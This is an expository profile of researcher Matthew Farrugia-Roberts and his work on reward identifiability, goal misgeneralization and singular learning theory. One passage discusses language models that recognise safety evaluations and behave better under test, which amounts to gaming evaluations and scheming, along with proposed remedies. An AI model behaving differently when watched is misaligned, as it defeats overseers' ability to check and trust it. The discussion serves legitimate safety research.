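# Matthew Farrugia-Roberts on structural degeneracy, singular learning theory and reward identifiability

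## Career, aims and teaching

Matthew Farrugia-Roberts is an AI safety researcher and, since 2024, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Oxford. The research concerns artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numbers that a computer tunes on data, rather than on rules that a programmer writes. Tuning can often reach the same measured result in several ways. For example, two networks may behave identically despite having different numbers. Two agents may also behave identically in training but turn out to have different goals. Farrugia-Roberts and various co-authors study when this happens and what it means for AI safety. Some of the work draws on singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's statistical theory of models in which different internal settings can produce the same behaviour.

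### Career

Farrugia-Roberts completed a science degree and then a master's in computer science at the University of Melbourne, with an exchange semester at ETH Zürich. On the Oxford department's website, Farrugia-Roberts reports specialising during those years in the theory of computation and statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can infer from limited data. The master's thesis included a literature survey on singular learning theory.

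In 2021, Farrugia-Roberts was an intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, supervised by the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave. The project led to a jointly first-authored paper on what an observer can learn about an agent's rewards. Farrugia-Roberts then worked as a research assistant at Melbourne's Centre for AI and Digital Ethics, and later at the Krueger AI Safety Lab in Cambridge. Farrugia-Roberts was also a research associate at Timaeus, an organisation that applies SLT to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Shortly before moving to Oxford, Farrugia-Roberts held freelance research contracts with both the Krueger lab and Timaeus.

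### Aims and views

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asks researchers on its website why they care about AI existential safety. Farrugia-Roberts answers that human intelligence is foundational to society, so advanced artificial intelligence stands to have foundational effects too. These could range from enormous benefits to extinction, depending on how people design the systems. Farrugia-Roberts doesn't give a probability for either extreme.

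Farrugia-Roberts warns that an advanced system with goals incompatible with human ones may act against people. The risk grows if goals emerge unexpectedly during learning, or if they differ from those the designers would have chosen. Farrugia-Roberts therefore wants to "demonstrate, understand, and control the emergence of goals" in deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial, error and reward. That means defining goal-directed behaviour in a way that an observer can apply from outside, finding the mechanisms inside a network that produce it, and working out how the network's architecture, training environment and learning algorithm influence both. On the Oxford page, Farrugia-Roberts names the foundations of intelligence, learning and computation as the main interest, and writes of being "still very much a student in these topics".

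Some of Farrugia-Roberts's more pointed views are in comments on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. The 2026 post *a framework for eval awareness* discussed a problem with safety evaluations, the tests developers run on a model before releasing it. Language models increasingly recognise these tests, and when they do, they may behave better than they will in use. One remedy in the post was to train models to behave "deontologically" towards evaluations, that is, to disregard the consequences of how evaluators judge them.

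Farrugia-Roberts objected that the proposal seemed to restate its own goal, since it would stop models from conditioning their behaviour on the knowledge that they are being tested by somehow getting them not to condition on it. Farrugia-Roberts also objected that the reasoning was circular. Developers run these evaluations so that they do not have to take a model's good intentions on trust. If an evaluation works only on a model that will not scheme, it assumes those good intentions from the start. Farrugia-Roberts allowed that the assumption might be acceptable in a test of something unrelated to scheming.

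The first objection now has at least a partial answer. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes training models to help evaluators reach accurate beliefs about how the models will behave in deployment. One version trains a model further on artificial documents about such cooperation, and in five cases it closed 70 to 100% of the gap between behaviour in evaluation and in deployment. The approach is still circular, because a developer who applies this training to a new model must check whether it worked, and a model that had merely learned to look cooperative could pass the same check.

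Another comment concerned a chess analogy in which a human and an AI partner play on the same side. The human may move only after rolling a six, and has told the partner to put winning above everything else. The analogy's author concluded that even a perfectly aligned system might come to restrict human agency. Farrugia-Roberts replied that the example misdescribes what the human wants, because the stated objective leaves out part of the human's goal. If the human wants some control as well as victory, a partner that truly shares the human's goals will accept a lower chance of winning to let the human play. If "winning" already includes the desired amount of control, the human has no reason to mind a partner that pursues winning alone.

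Farrugia-Roberts added that an imperfectly aligned partner turns the situation into a game with three players. The human could threaten to make bad moves unless the partner shares control. The partner would then have to negotiate or immobilise the human's piece, the queen, which would be a serious disadvantage against an opponent with no such handicap. This is a good diagnosis of the analogy, but it is less reassuring in practice because nobody knows how to specify how much control people want.

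Some writers on AI risk cite W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, a result from cybernetics, as a limit on human control over more capable systems. In one version of the law, a disturber has D possible moves, a regulator has R possible responses, and for any given response, different moves lead to different outcomes. The regulator can at best reduce the number of outcomes to D/R. Farrugia-Roberts has asked how this ratio implies a limit on controlling AI, and guessed that the argument treats greater capability as having more possible moves, a premise the law itself does not supply.

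### Teaching and expository work

From June 2022 to February 2024, Farrugia-Roberts and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at Melbourne, ran a weekly AI safety reading group at metauni, a small community of scholars who meet in three-dimensional virtual worlds. Three to five people came each week, mostly to discuss and criticise technical papers, with some philosophy and AI ethics. Farrugia-Roberts writes in *AI Safety Reading Group at metauni* that the group had a sizable effect on at least the writer's own career. Murfet later became a co-author on the singular learning theory work. After moving to Oxford, Farrugia-Roberts started another reading group with students there.

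A less successful project began in 2023 with a grant of about $10,500 through Manifund, a platform for funding small projects in public. The grant paid for six weeks of work on a literature review introducing newcomers to SLT. Gleave, who awarded it, set out his doubts on the page for *Introductory resources for Singular Learning Theory*. He thought the field needed a replacement for classical learning theory, because experiments contradict its predictions about deep networks. But he noted that grand theories of deep learning appear regularly and rarely work out, and that SLT had existed for decades before machine learning researchers took much notice. He was also unsure that the theory would help alignment even if it did explain networks, although he thought understanding would help more with building reliable systems than with building systems that work most of the time. He described the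 grant as a willingness to "give it a shot" and explicitly not as an endorsement.

The six weeks produced a plan for the review but little text. In a progress report on the same page, Farrugia-Roberts wrote, "I consider this project to have failed." That verdict is too strict, because in the same weeks Farrugia-Roberts replicated an earlier experiment on in-context learning, a trained model's ability to pick up a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. The replication became the foundation of a joint paper on how transformers, the type of network behind current language models, develop during training. Farrugia-Roberts also learned to run experiments on TPUs, Google's specialised machine-learning chips, and gave a recorded tutorial on using them free of charge. This experience led Farrugia-Roberts to learn JAX, a Google library for fast numerical computing,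 and plan a course on it. Farrugia-Roberts has since offered one called "Hi, JAX!".

Three publications by other researchers partly filled the gap left by the review: a summary by Watanabe and two methods papers on measuring degeneracy. A network is degenerate when its parameters can change in some directions with little or no effect. Farrugia-Roberts thought these publications were enough for researchers in the meantime, but still saw a need for a comprehensive and accessible introduction.

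Farrugia-Roberts has since pursued that aim with Iliad, which describes itself in *Announcing* (2026) as "an umbrella organization for applied math for AI alignment". By June 2026 Farrugia-Roberts reported steering the development of introductory SLT material in partnership with the organization. Iliad runs a full-time alignment course for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. In May 2026 it published the course materials, the work of around 20 contributors, which include a one-day module on SLT.

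The module starts with the observation that some parameter settings of a large network correspond to structurally simpler networks. It describes degeneracy through the map from a network's parameters to its behaviour, the Fisher information matrix (a measure of how sharply the model's predictions change as the parameters change), and the curvature of the training error. Students then learn about the local learning coefficient, a single number that measures degeneracy by how fast the volume of nearly-as-good settings shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The day ends with Watanabe's free energy formula, which connects the coefficient to Bayesian learning.

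Farrugia-Roberts has also done some of this explaining in public comments. One reader asked whether singularities, the special points at the centre of the theory, are places where the curve of best solutions crosses itself. Farrugia-Roberts warned that looking at the curve is not enough, because the shape of the function around it also matters. For example, xy and x²y² both equal zero on the same pair of crossing lines, but the slope of xy is zero only at the crossing, while the slope of x²y² is zero everywhere on the lines.

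### Basic concepts: a mouse in a maze

A simulated mouse looking for cheese in a maze can illustrate the terms that the research relies on. The neural network that controls the mouse takes a picture of the maze as input and returns a probability for each possible move (up, down, left or right). The network has layers of simple units between its input and output. Each unit multiplies the signals from the layer before by weights, adds them up along with a constant (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed curve. The full list of weights and biases is called the network's *parameter* (in the singular). It is a point, θ, in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The network's *function* is the complete rule that takes each picture to its move probabilities.

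Training needs a score. Suppose that an expert has recorded the right move for many mazes. The *loss*, L(θ), could then be the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the expert's move. It is zero if the network is always certain and always right, and it grows as the network puts less probability on the right moves. *Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameter a little the other way:

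θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The small number η sets the size of the step. In practice the computer estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, so each step takes less computation but is noisier.

Reinforcement learning does without the expert. The mouse tries moves, and a *reward function* assigns a number to each step, say 1 for the step that reaches the cheese and 0 for any other. A rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation is a *policy*, so the network's function is here the mouse's policy. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

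r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a mouse that reaches the cheese on its third step gets a return of 0.9², or 0.81. A mouse that takes five steps gets 0.9⁴, about 0.66. If three steps is the best that any policy can do in that maze, the slower mouse has a *regret* of about 0.15, the gap between the optimal return and its own. Training adjusts the parameter so that the average return over many mazes rises, and regret falls.

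None of these quantities necessarily determines what underlies it. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the parameter but not the function. In *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, Farrugia-Roberts studies the set of all parameters that share a function. This set is simple for almost every parameter and much richer for a rare few. Similarly, different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. If the reward for reaching the cheese is 2 instead of 1, the mouse's best routes stay the same, so someone who watches a perfect mouse cannot tell which reward it is working for.

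The mouse's goal can be just as uncertain. Suppose that the cheese lies in the top right corner of every training maze. A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that heads for the corner then earn the same return, and both have zero regret if they take the shortest route. They behave differently only once somebody moves the cheese. The problem also arises outside reinforcement learning. In the position paper *You Are What You Eat* (2025), Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues argue that two networks can perform equally well on their training data but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and therefore generalise differently. They conclude that standard testing cannot adequately assure the safety of widely deployed, generally intelligent systems. Across his papers on weights, rewards and goals, Farrugia-Roberts studies what the data and the training process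 leave undetermined.

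## Which reward explains behaviour, and which goal an agent learns

Designers sometimes know how they want an agent to behave but cannot write down a reward function that produces that behaviour. They may then use *reward learning*, in which an algorithm infers the reward from data about what people want, such as demonstrations of a task or judgements about which of two attempts is better. Usually several rewards fit the data, however much of it there is. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which rewards fit equally well for the most common kinds of data, and when the differences between them matter. Joar Skalse and Farrugia-Roberts were joint first authors, and Stuart Russell, Alessandro Abate and Adam Gleave were co-authors.

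### Rewards that fit the same data

Suppose the true reward function is R and the algorithm would learn some object f(R), such as the expert's policy, from unlimited data. Any other reward function with the same f fits the data equally well. Grouping all reward functions that share the same f gives the *invariance partition* of f. R is only partially identifiable when the algorithm can find the right group but has no basis for choosing within it.

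Each use of a reward has a partition too. Let g(R) be whatever the designers want to compute from the reward, say an optimal policy. Confusing two rewards does no harm if g is the same for both. The data therefore suffice for the use exactly when, for every pair of rewards,

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In other words, each group of f must lie inside a single group of g. By the same test, one data source is at least as informative as another if each of its groups lies inside a single group of the other. Some pairs cannot be ranked, because each source separates rewards that the other does not. Combining such a pair always leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. Processing the data never reduces ambiguity, since anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f.

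Skalse and colleagues describe each group by the changes you can make to a reward without moving it out of the group. Below, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′.

*Potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward to

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent receives a bonus on entering a state and loses the same discounted amount on leaving it. Over a whole episode these terms cancel, and the return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so the ranking of its options stays the same.

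*S′-redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action but keeps the average fixed. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, each with probability 1/2. Rewards of (1, 1) and (0, 2) for the two outcomes both average 1. The Q-function, which gives the expected return of taking an action and then following a given policy, depends on the reward only through this average, so it is the same for both rewards.

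An *optimality-preserving transformation* is any change that leaves the same actions optimal in every state. Formally, a new reward R₂ qualifies if there is a function Ψ on states such that

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action was optimal under the old reward. Here Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. Optimal actions attain it and the rest fall short. Potential shaping and S′-redistribution are special cases, and so is doubling every reward.

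### What demonstrations and comparisons reveal

An optimal expert's policy determines the reward only up to optimality-preserving transformations, because it shows which actions are best but not by how much. Even this requires assuming that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. Without that assumption, a reward of zero everywhere would explain any behaviour, since every action would be optimal.

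An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about the reward if the mistakes follow a known pattern. A *Boltzmann-rational* expert takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the best return after taking that action minus the best return from s, and β measures how strongly the expert favours better actions. The more return a mistake loses, the rarer it is, so the frequencies of mistakes show how much worse each action is. This determines the reward except for potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

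Comparisons work in a similar way. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who sees two stretches of behaviour with returns G₁ and G₂, and prefers the second with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

Suppose β = 1 and the judge compares a single step with doing nothing, which has a return of 0. The judge prefers the step about 73% of the time if its reward is 1, and about 88% of the time if its reward is 2. An algorithm that observes the frequency p can calculate the reward as log(p/(1 − p))/β. Repeating this for every step recovers the reward of every transition that can occur in the environment. If the judge compares only whole episodes from the start, the algorithm can't detect some potential shaping or determine the rewards of transitions that no episode reaches.

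A judge who never errs prefers the step 100% of the time in both cases, and so reveals only the order of the rewards. That order may not be enough even to find an optimal policy. For example, a one-step game might offer a safe action that pays 1 and a gamble that pays 0 or 3 with equal probability. The gamble averages 1.5, so it is better. If its top prize were 1.5, it would average 0.75 and the safe action would be better. The judge ranks the three outcomes identically in both games. Longer games can reveal more, since the judge may compare one large reward with two small ones in a row.

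The advantage of noise thus depends on the Boltzmann model and doesn't hold for human error in general. If β is unknown, the comparisons determine only the product βR, not the scale of the reward. If people err because they are tired or distracted, how often they err may be unrelated to the size of the reward.

### Using a learned reward somewhere else

These results are mostly reassuring as long as the environment stays the same. Finding an optimal policy requires knowing only which actions are optimal, and nearly all the data sources in the paper are enough to determine that. The main exception is error-free comparisons.

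If two rewards have the same Q-function in training, a different action can be better under each once the environment changes. Suppose the action that led to two states with equal probability always leads to the first in deployment. That action is now worth 1 under the rewards (1, 1) and 0 under (0, 2). If another action always gives 0.5, the first action is better under (1, 1) and the other is better under (0, 2).

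Theorem 4.2 of the paper generalises this example to any true reward and any two sets of transition probabilities, one for training and one for deployment. For any choice of numbers, one for each action whose probabilities differ, some reward function has exactly the right Q-function in training but gives those actions the chosen numbers as expected rewards in deployment. In the example, rewards of (x, 2 − x) average 1 in training for every x, but give x in deployment. The general proof also solves two linear equations, one for each environment. The result covers everything that an algorithm could compute from a Q-function, including optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrations.

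Even a tiny change in the probabilities is enough, but the misleading rewards must then be extreme. If the first state's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.51, rewards of (−49, 51) average 1 in training and 0 in deployment. A learner that knew all rewards were between 0 and 2 could rule these out, and would place the deployment average between 0.98 and 1.02. The theorem therefore identifies a risk for learners that know nothing else about the reward, but it does not show that every small change is disastrous.

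More varied data can help too. A judge who compares the two outcomes directly can tell (1, 1) from (0, 2). A learner can also tell them apart if it has Q-values from a second environment with different probabilities, because those Q-values give a second equation.

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action, not on the next state. This rules out S′-redistribution, so the Q-function determines the reward uniquely. Researchers often make this assumption for convenience, since a modeller can add extra states to represent the outcome. But Skalse and colleagues point out that a learner may have no data about those extra states. The assumption is then a claim about what people value, and it is often false. For example, someone who bets on a coin toss cares how the coin lands.

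All these results describe the best case, in which the algorithm has unlimited data and the right model of the human. Because they assume unlimited data, they don't show how many demonstrations are enough. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines which errors in the standard models still allow sound inferences, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combine that analysis with the earlier one. They note that most algorithms assume exponential discounting and indifference to risk, while psychologists find that people tend to discount hyperbolically and often care about risk. They also cite experiments in which wrong models of the human led to large errors in the inferred reward. Learning the model and the reward together from the same behaviour does not easily fix this. Stuart Armstrong and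 Sören Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations then always faces degenerate solutions.

### When a trained agent follows the wrong goal

Even if the designers have the right reward, training may produce the mouse that heads for the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*: the agent stays capable in new situations but acts as if it had an unintended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), joint first authors Karim Abdel Sadek and Farrugia-Roberts, with David Krueger, Michael Dennis and others, ask which training objectives allow this.

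The paper calls each configuration of the environment a *level*. For the mouse, a level fixes the walls and the starting positions. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and a possible *proxy goal* is to reach the top left corner. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, for example when the cheese is in that corner. It is *distinguishing*, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing. The danger arises when distinguishing levels make up a small share α of training but a large share of deployment.

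The standard objective in reinforcement learning, *maximum expected value*, is to maximise average return over a fixed distribution of training levels. Under the alternative, *minimax expected regret*, an adversary chooses the levels that maximise each policy's regret, and the aim is to find the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. Training rarely reaches an exact optimum, so the paper allows a tolerance ε in both objectives.

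Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01), and training can stop once the average return is within 0.05 of the best (ε = 0.05). A mouse that always heads for the corner does perfectly in the other 99% of levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Its average return is at most 0.01 below the best, so training could stop there. If every deployment level is distinguishing by a margin of 0.5, the mouse falls more than 0.5 short of the best return in deployment. By Theorem 1, such a policy exists whenever α is at most ε. The theorem does not show that training will find this mouse rather than a cheese-seeking one, which also meets the tolerance. A larger α is not necessarily safe either. At α = 0.06, a mouse that loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level loses only 0.03 on average, which is still within the tolerance.

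By Theorem 2, a policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for any mix of levels. The agent can see which level it is in, so an optimal policy has no regret on any level, and the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mix, including the one in deployment. The corner-seeking mouse does not meet this condition, because the adversary can choose a mix made up entirely of mazes where the mouse's regret is more than 0.5.

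This guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of the objective, and it rules out incompetence as well as wrong goals. It is also much harder to achieve, because an agent with an average shortfall of 0.05 can still fail completely in rare levels, which a worst-case shortfall of 0.05 does not allow. The guarantee weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant about its level. Some regret may then be unavoidable in the worst levels, and the objective gives no incentive to reduce regret below that amount in other levels.

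An adversary that minimises return is not a good substitute for one that maximises regret. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimising return, the adversary filled about 80% of its store with mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese, and the resulting agents performed badly even in ordinary levels. A regret-maximising adversary has no incentive to keep impossible mazes, because they have zero regret.

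### Experiments in three grid worlds

The experiments use mazes on a 13 × 13 grid with random walls. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the cheese is in the top left corner in non-distinguishing levels and can be anywhere in distinguishing levels. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) later simplified this environment to study stages of training. In *Cheese on a Dish*, the proxy goal is a dish that normally lies under the cheese. In *Keys and Chests*, the mouse earns reward by opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting keys is nearly always useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time collecting them.

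The paper compares the ordinary training method, *domain randomization*, which samples fresh levels from a fixed distribution, with two regret-based methods. *Prioritized level replay* (PLR) stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. *ACCEL* also edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could change a maze's walls but not move the cheese, so ACCEL could produce variants of the rare distinguishing levels but could not create one from an ordinary level.

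Both regret-based methods need an estimate of regret. The practical version subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved in that level. For comparison, an "oracle" version computes the best possible return exactly.

Domain randomization needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalize correctly in Cheese in the Corner, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%. The failures at lower shares came mostly from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from a lack of ability, since the agents still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal.

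Regret-based runs took roughly twice as long, so part of their advantage might have come from extra computation. To check this, the researchers trained agents for longer in Cheese on a Dish. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained with domain randomization gradually stopped misgeneralizing. With fewer, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

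The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate of regret did worse than domain randomization. Distinguishing levels have few chests, so the mouse seldom gets a high return there by chance. If it could open three chests but has never opened more than one, and still opens one, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is large. ACCEL then fills its store with the wrong levels and makes the problem worse by copying them.

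Researchers are still working on how to estimate regret, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time, because regret requires the optimal policy and is therefore intractable in complex environments. This criterion may work poorly against goal misgeneralization. A mouse that always goes to the corner seldom reaches cheese elsewhere, so the method would treat the mazes that could correct it as too hard and rarely choose them.

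The results also depend on which goal is easier for the network to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers encoded the dish six times in the mouse's input and the cheese only once. When they encoded each once, even domain randomization was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. Theorem 1 doesn't account for such preferences, but Brown and Young try to predict them in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained 108 maze agents to seek one coloured shape, or two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second.

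### Do the assumptions hold?

Designers can use minimax regret training without knowing the proxy goal, but they must be able to generate levels that expose it. If the training distribution contains no such levels, PLR cannot select them. ACCEL still generalized well in that case when its edits could move the cheese, but only because someone had chosen to let the cheese's position vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues hope that more capable AI will make better adversaries. Better adversaries would help search a given space of levels, but Theorem 2 guarantees nothing about situations outside that space.

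The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing levels, and work on reward learning gives reason to doubt that it will be. Suppose that designers infer the mouse's reward from demonstrations in mazes where the cheese is always in the corner. A reward for reaching the cheese and a reward for reaching the corner fit these demonstrations equally well. If the algorithm selects the corner reward, the adversary will search for mazes in which the mouse does not go to the corner, and training will teach it to go there. Regret-based training would then instil the wrong goal more thoroughly than ordinary training does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases of this kind, and leave the problem to future work.

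Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise a more recent objection to regret itself. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, they argue that measuring performance against an optimal policy, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do, cannot separate disappointing outcomes from catastrophic ones. They propose comparing performance instead with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with what would happen if the world developed in a way unrelated to human preferences. The objection holds for the experiments, since a mouse that misses its cheese leaves nobody worse off than if there were no mouse. It is weaker against Theorem 2, because a small enough worst-case regret also excludes catastrophes. But if the scale of returns is so wide that a catastrophe lowers the return by less than ε, the theorem does not rule it out.

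## When different weights compute the same function

Two parameters that compute the same function give the same output for every input, so they can never lead to different behaviour, unlike two rewards that fit the same training data. The difference between the parameters still matters during training, because gradient descent moves through the space of parameters, and the way functions are laid out in that space affects where it goes.

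Farrugia-Roberts's master's thesis at Melbourne, *Structural Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (December 2022), is about this layout. It surveys SLT and contains most of the results of two papers that Farrugia-Roberts published alone in 2023, the one on functional equivalence and path connectivity and *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*.

### The equivalents of a small network

The papers study a network with one input x, one output and a single layer of h hidden units in between. It computes

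f(x) = d + a₁ tanh(b₁x + c₁) + … + aₕ tanh(bₕx + cₕ)

Each hidden unit has an incoming weight b, a bias c and an outgoing weight a, and the output has a bias d. A parameter for a network with h hidden units therefore consists of 3h + 1 numbers. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The results extend to networks with several inputs and outputs, where the incoming and outgoing weights become vectors.

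Swapping two units never changes the function. Neither does negating a unit, which replaces (a, b, c) with (−a, −b, −c), because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) and the minus signs cancel. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that almost all parameters have no other equivalents. There are h! ways to order h units and 2ʰ ways to choose their signs, so each such parameter is one of 2ʰ × h! equivalents, or 48 for three units. These equivalents are isolated points, so any small change to one of them changes the function.

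The exceptions are the reducible parameters, whose function a smaller network could compute. Sussmann showed that a parameter is reducible exactly when it meets at least one of four conditions, and each condition suggests a way to remove a unit:

1. aᵢ = 0 for some unit. It contributes nothing, so you can delete it.
2. bᵢ = 0 for some unit. It contributes the constant aᵢ tanh(cᵢ), so you can add that to d and delete the unit.
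3. (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (bⱼ, cⱼ) for two different units. They produce the same curve, so you can merge them and add their outgoing weights.
4. (bᵢ, cᵢ) = (−bⱼ, −cⱼ) for two different units. Their curves are negatives of each other, so you can merge them and subtract one outgoing weight from the other.

Suppose a network has d = 0 and three units with (a, b, c) equal to (2, 1, 0), (3, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). It computes

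2 tanh(x) + 3 tanh(x) + tanh(−x) = 4 tanh(x)

One unit would be enough, so the parameter has rank 1. In a network that has only one unit, this function has just two parameters, (4, 1, 0) and (−4, −1, 0), and they are isolated. The three-unit network has infinitely many. If the incoming weights and biases stay as they are, every choice of outgoing weights with

a₁ + a₂ − a₃ = 4

gives the same function. The solutions form a plane, which contains (2, 3, 1) but also (4, 0, 0) and (100, −90, 6). There are other families too. If the first unit computes 4 tanh(x) alone and the other two have outgoing weights of zero, their incoming weights and biases can take any values. This family has four dimensions.

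To find out whether two parameters are equivalent, Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that turns every parameter into a standard representative of its class. It first reduces the parameter by removing redundant units one at a time, leaving a *blank* unit (0, 0, 0) in place of each. Then it negates any remaining unit whose incoming weight is negative, and sorts the units by decreasing incoming weight, using the biases to break ties. On the example it could run as follows:

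| Step | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Reduce: merge unit 1 into unit 2 | (0, 0, 0) | (5, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Reduce: merge unit 2 into unit 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−4, −1, 0) |
| Negate | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) |
| Sort | (4, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Merging the units in a different order gives the same last row. Two parameters compute the same function exactly when their last rows and output biases agree. In 1997, Stefan Rüger and Arnfried Ossen published an earlier algorithm that also negated and sorted units. But it had no reduction stage, so it could give different results for equivalent reducible parameters.

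Running the algorithm backwards gives the whole functional equivalence class. Each route a parameter could take to the standard form corresponds to a set of equations like the one for the plane above, and the class is the union of the solutions to all these sets. Some units jointly compute what one needed unit would, some cancel one another out, and some contribute constants that the output bias offsets.

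### Paths between equivalents

In the one-unit network, no path leads from (4, 1, 0) to (−4, −1, 0) without changing the function on the way. A second, blank unit makes such a path possible:

1. Move the blank unit's incoming weight from 0 to −1. Its outgoing weight is still zero, so the function doesn't change.
2. Lower the first unit's outgoing weight from 4 to 0 while moving the second's from 0 to −4 at the same rate. A quarter of the way along, the network computes 3 tanh(x) − tanh(−x), which is still 4 tanh(x).
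3. Move the first unit's incoming weight to 0. It is now blank.

The second unit is now (−4, −1, 0). Three similar steps, this time without a change of sign, move it back to the first position. Farrugia-Roberts calls each set of three steps a blank-exchange manoeuvre. Swapping two working units takes three manoeuvres, with the blank unit as temporary storage.

These manoeuvres make every reducible class connected. The algorithm's reduction stage corresponds to a series of straight moves within the class and leaves at least one blank unit. Blank exchanges can then negate and sort the units. So every parameter in the class has a path to the same standard form, and any two are connected through it.

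That path can be long, but it gets much shorter when many units are redundant. If the rank is at most half the number of units, at most seven straight segments connect any two equivalent parameters, however large the network is. This is because there are enough blank units to store all the working units at once, so they can move in parallel. The first segment shifts outgoing weights away from the redundant units. The next five move the working units into storage and out again to their new positions, and the last spreads the outgoing weights to match the target parameter. The seven-segment bound is the only main result of the paper that Farrugia-Roberts does not trace back to the thesis.

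Other researchers had found much of this structure earlier by starting from a small network and adding units. In 2000, Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari described three ways to add a hidden unit without changing the function: giving it an outgoing weight of zero, making it constant, or splitting an existing unit in two. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) extended this to any number of added units and proved that the resulting set of parameters is connected. In its setting, which has no negation symmetry, a function that needs three units has 6 isolated parameters in a three-unit network and 60 flat families of parameters, all joined together, in a four-unit network. The paper also showed that one extra unit per layer is enough to connect the best solutions of a deeper network, provided those solutions were the same up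 to reordering of units. Farrugia-Roberts acknowledges the overlap, and mainly adds the algorithm, the treatment of negation and the bound of seven.

Solutions can be connected and still be hard to find. Şimşek and colleagues trained networks to imitate a network with four hidden units. Networks with five units reached a perfect solution from only a fraction of 50 random starting points, while networks with 45 units did so consistently. They relate this to saddles, points where the loss is level but not at a minimum. Families of saddles inherited from smaller networks outnumber families of perfect solutions when a network has only a few spare units, and the reverse is true when it has many.

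### Compression and nearly redundant units

The reduction stage also compresses the network, since you can delete the blank units without changing its output. Farrugia-Roberts gives a faster version that always reaches the smallest equivalent network. It sets aside units with an incoming weight of zero, makes the other incoming weights positive by negating where necessary, and sorts the units so that mergeable ones are adjacent. It then merges each group and discards any whose outgoing weights sum to zero. Its running time grows as h log h, only slightly faster than the number of units, h.

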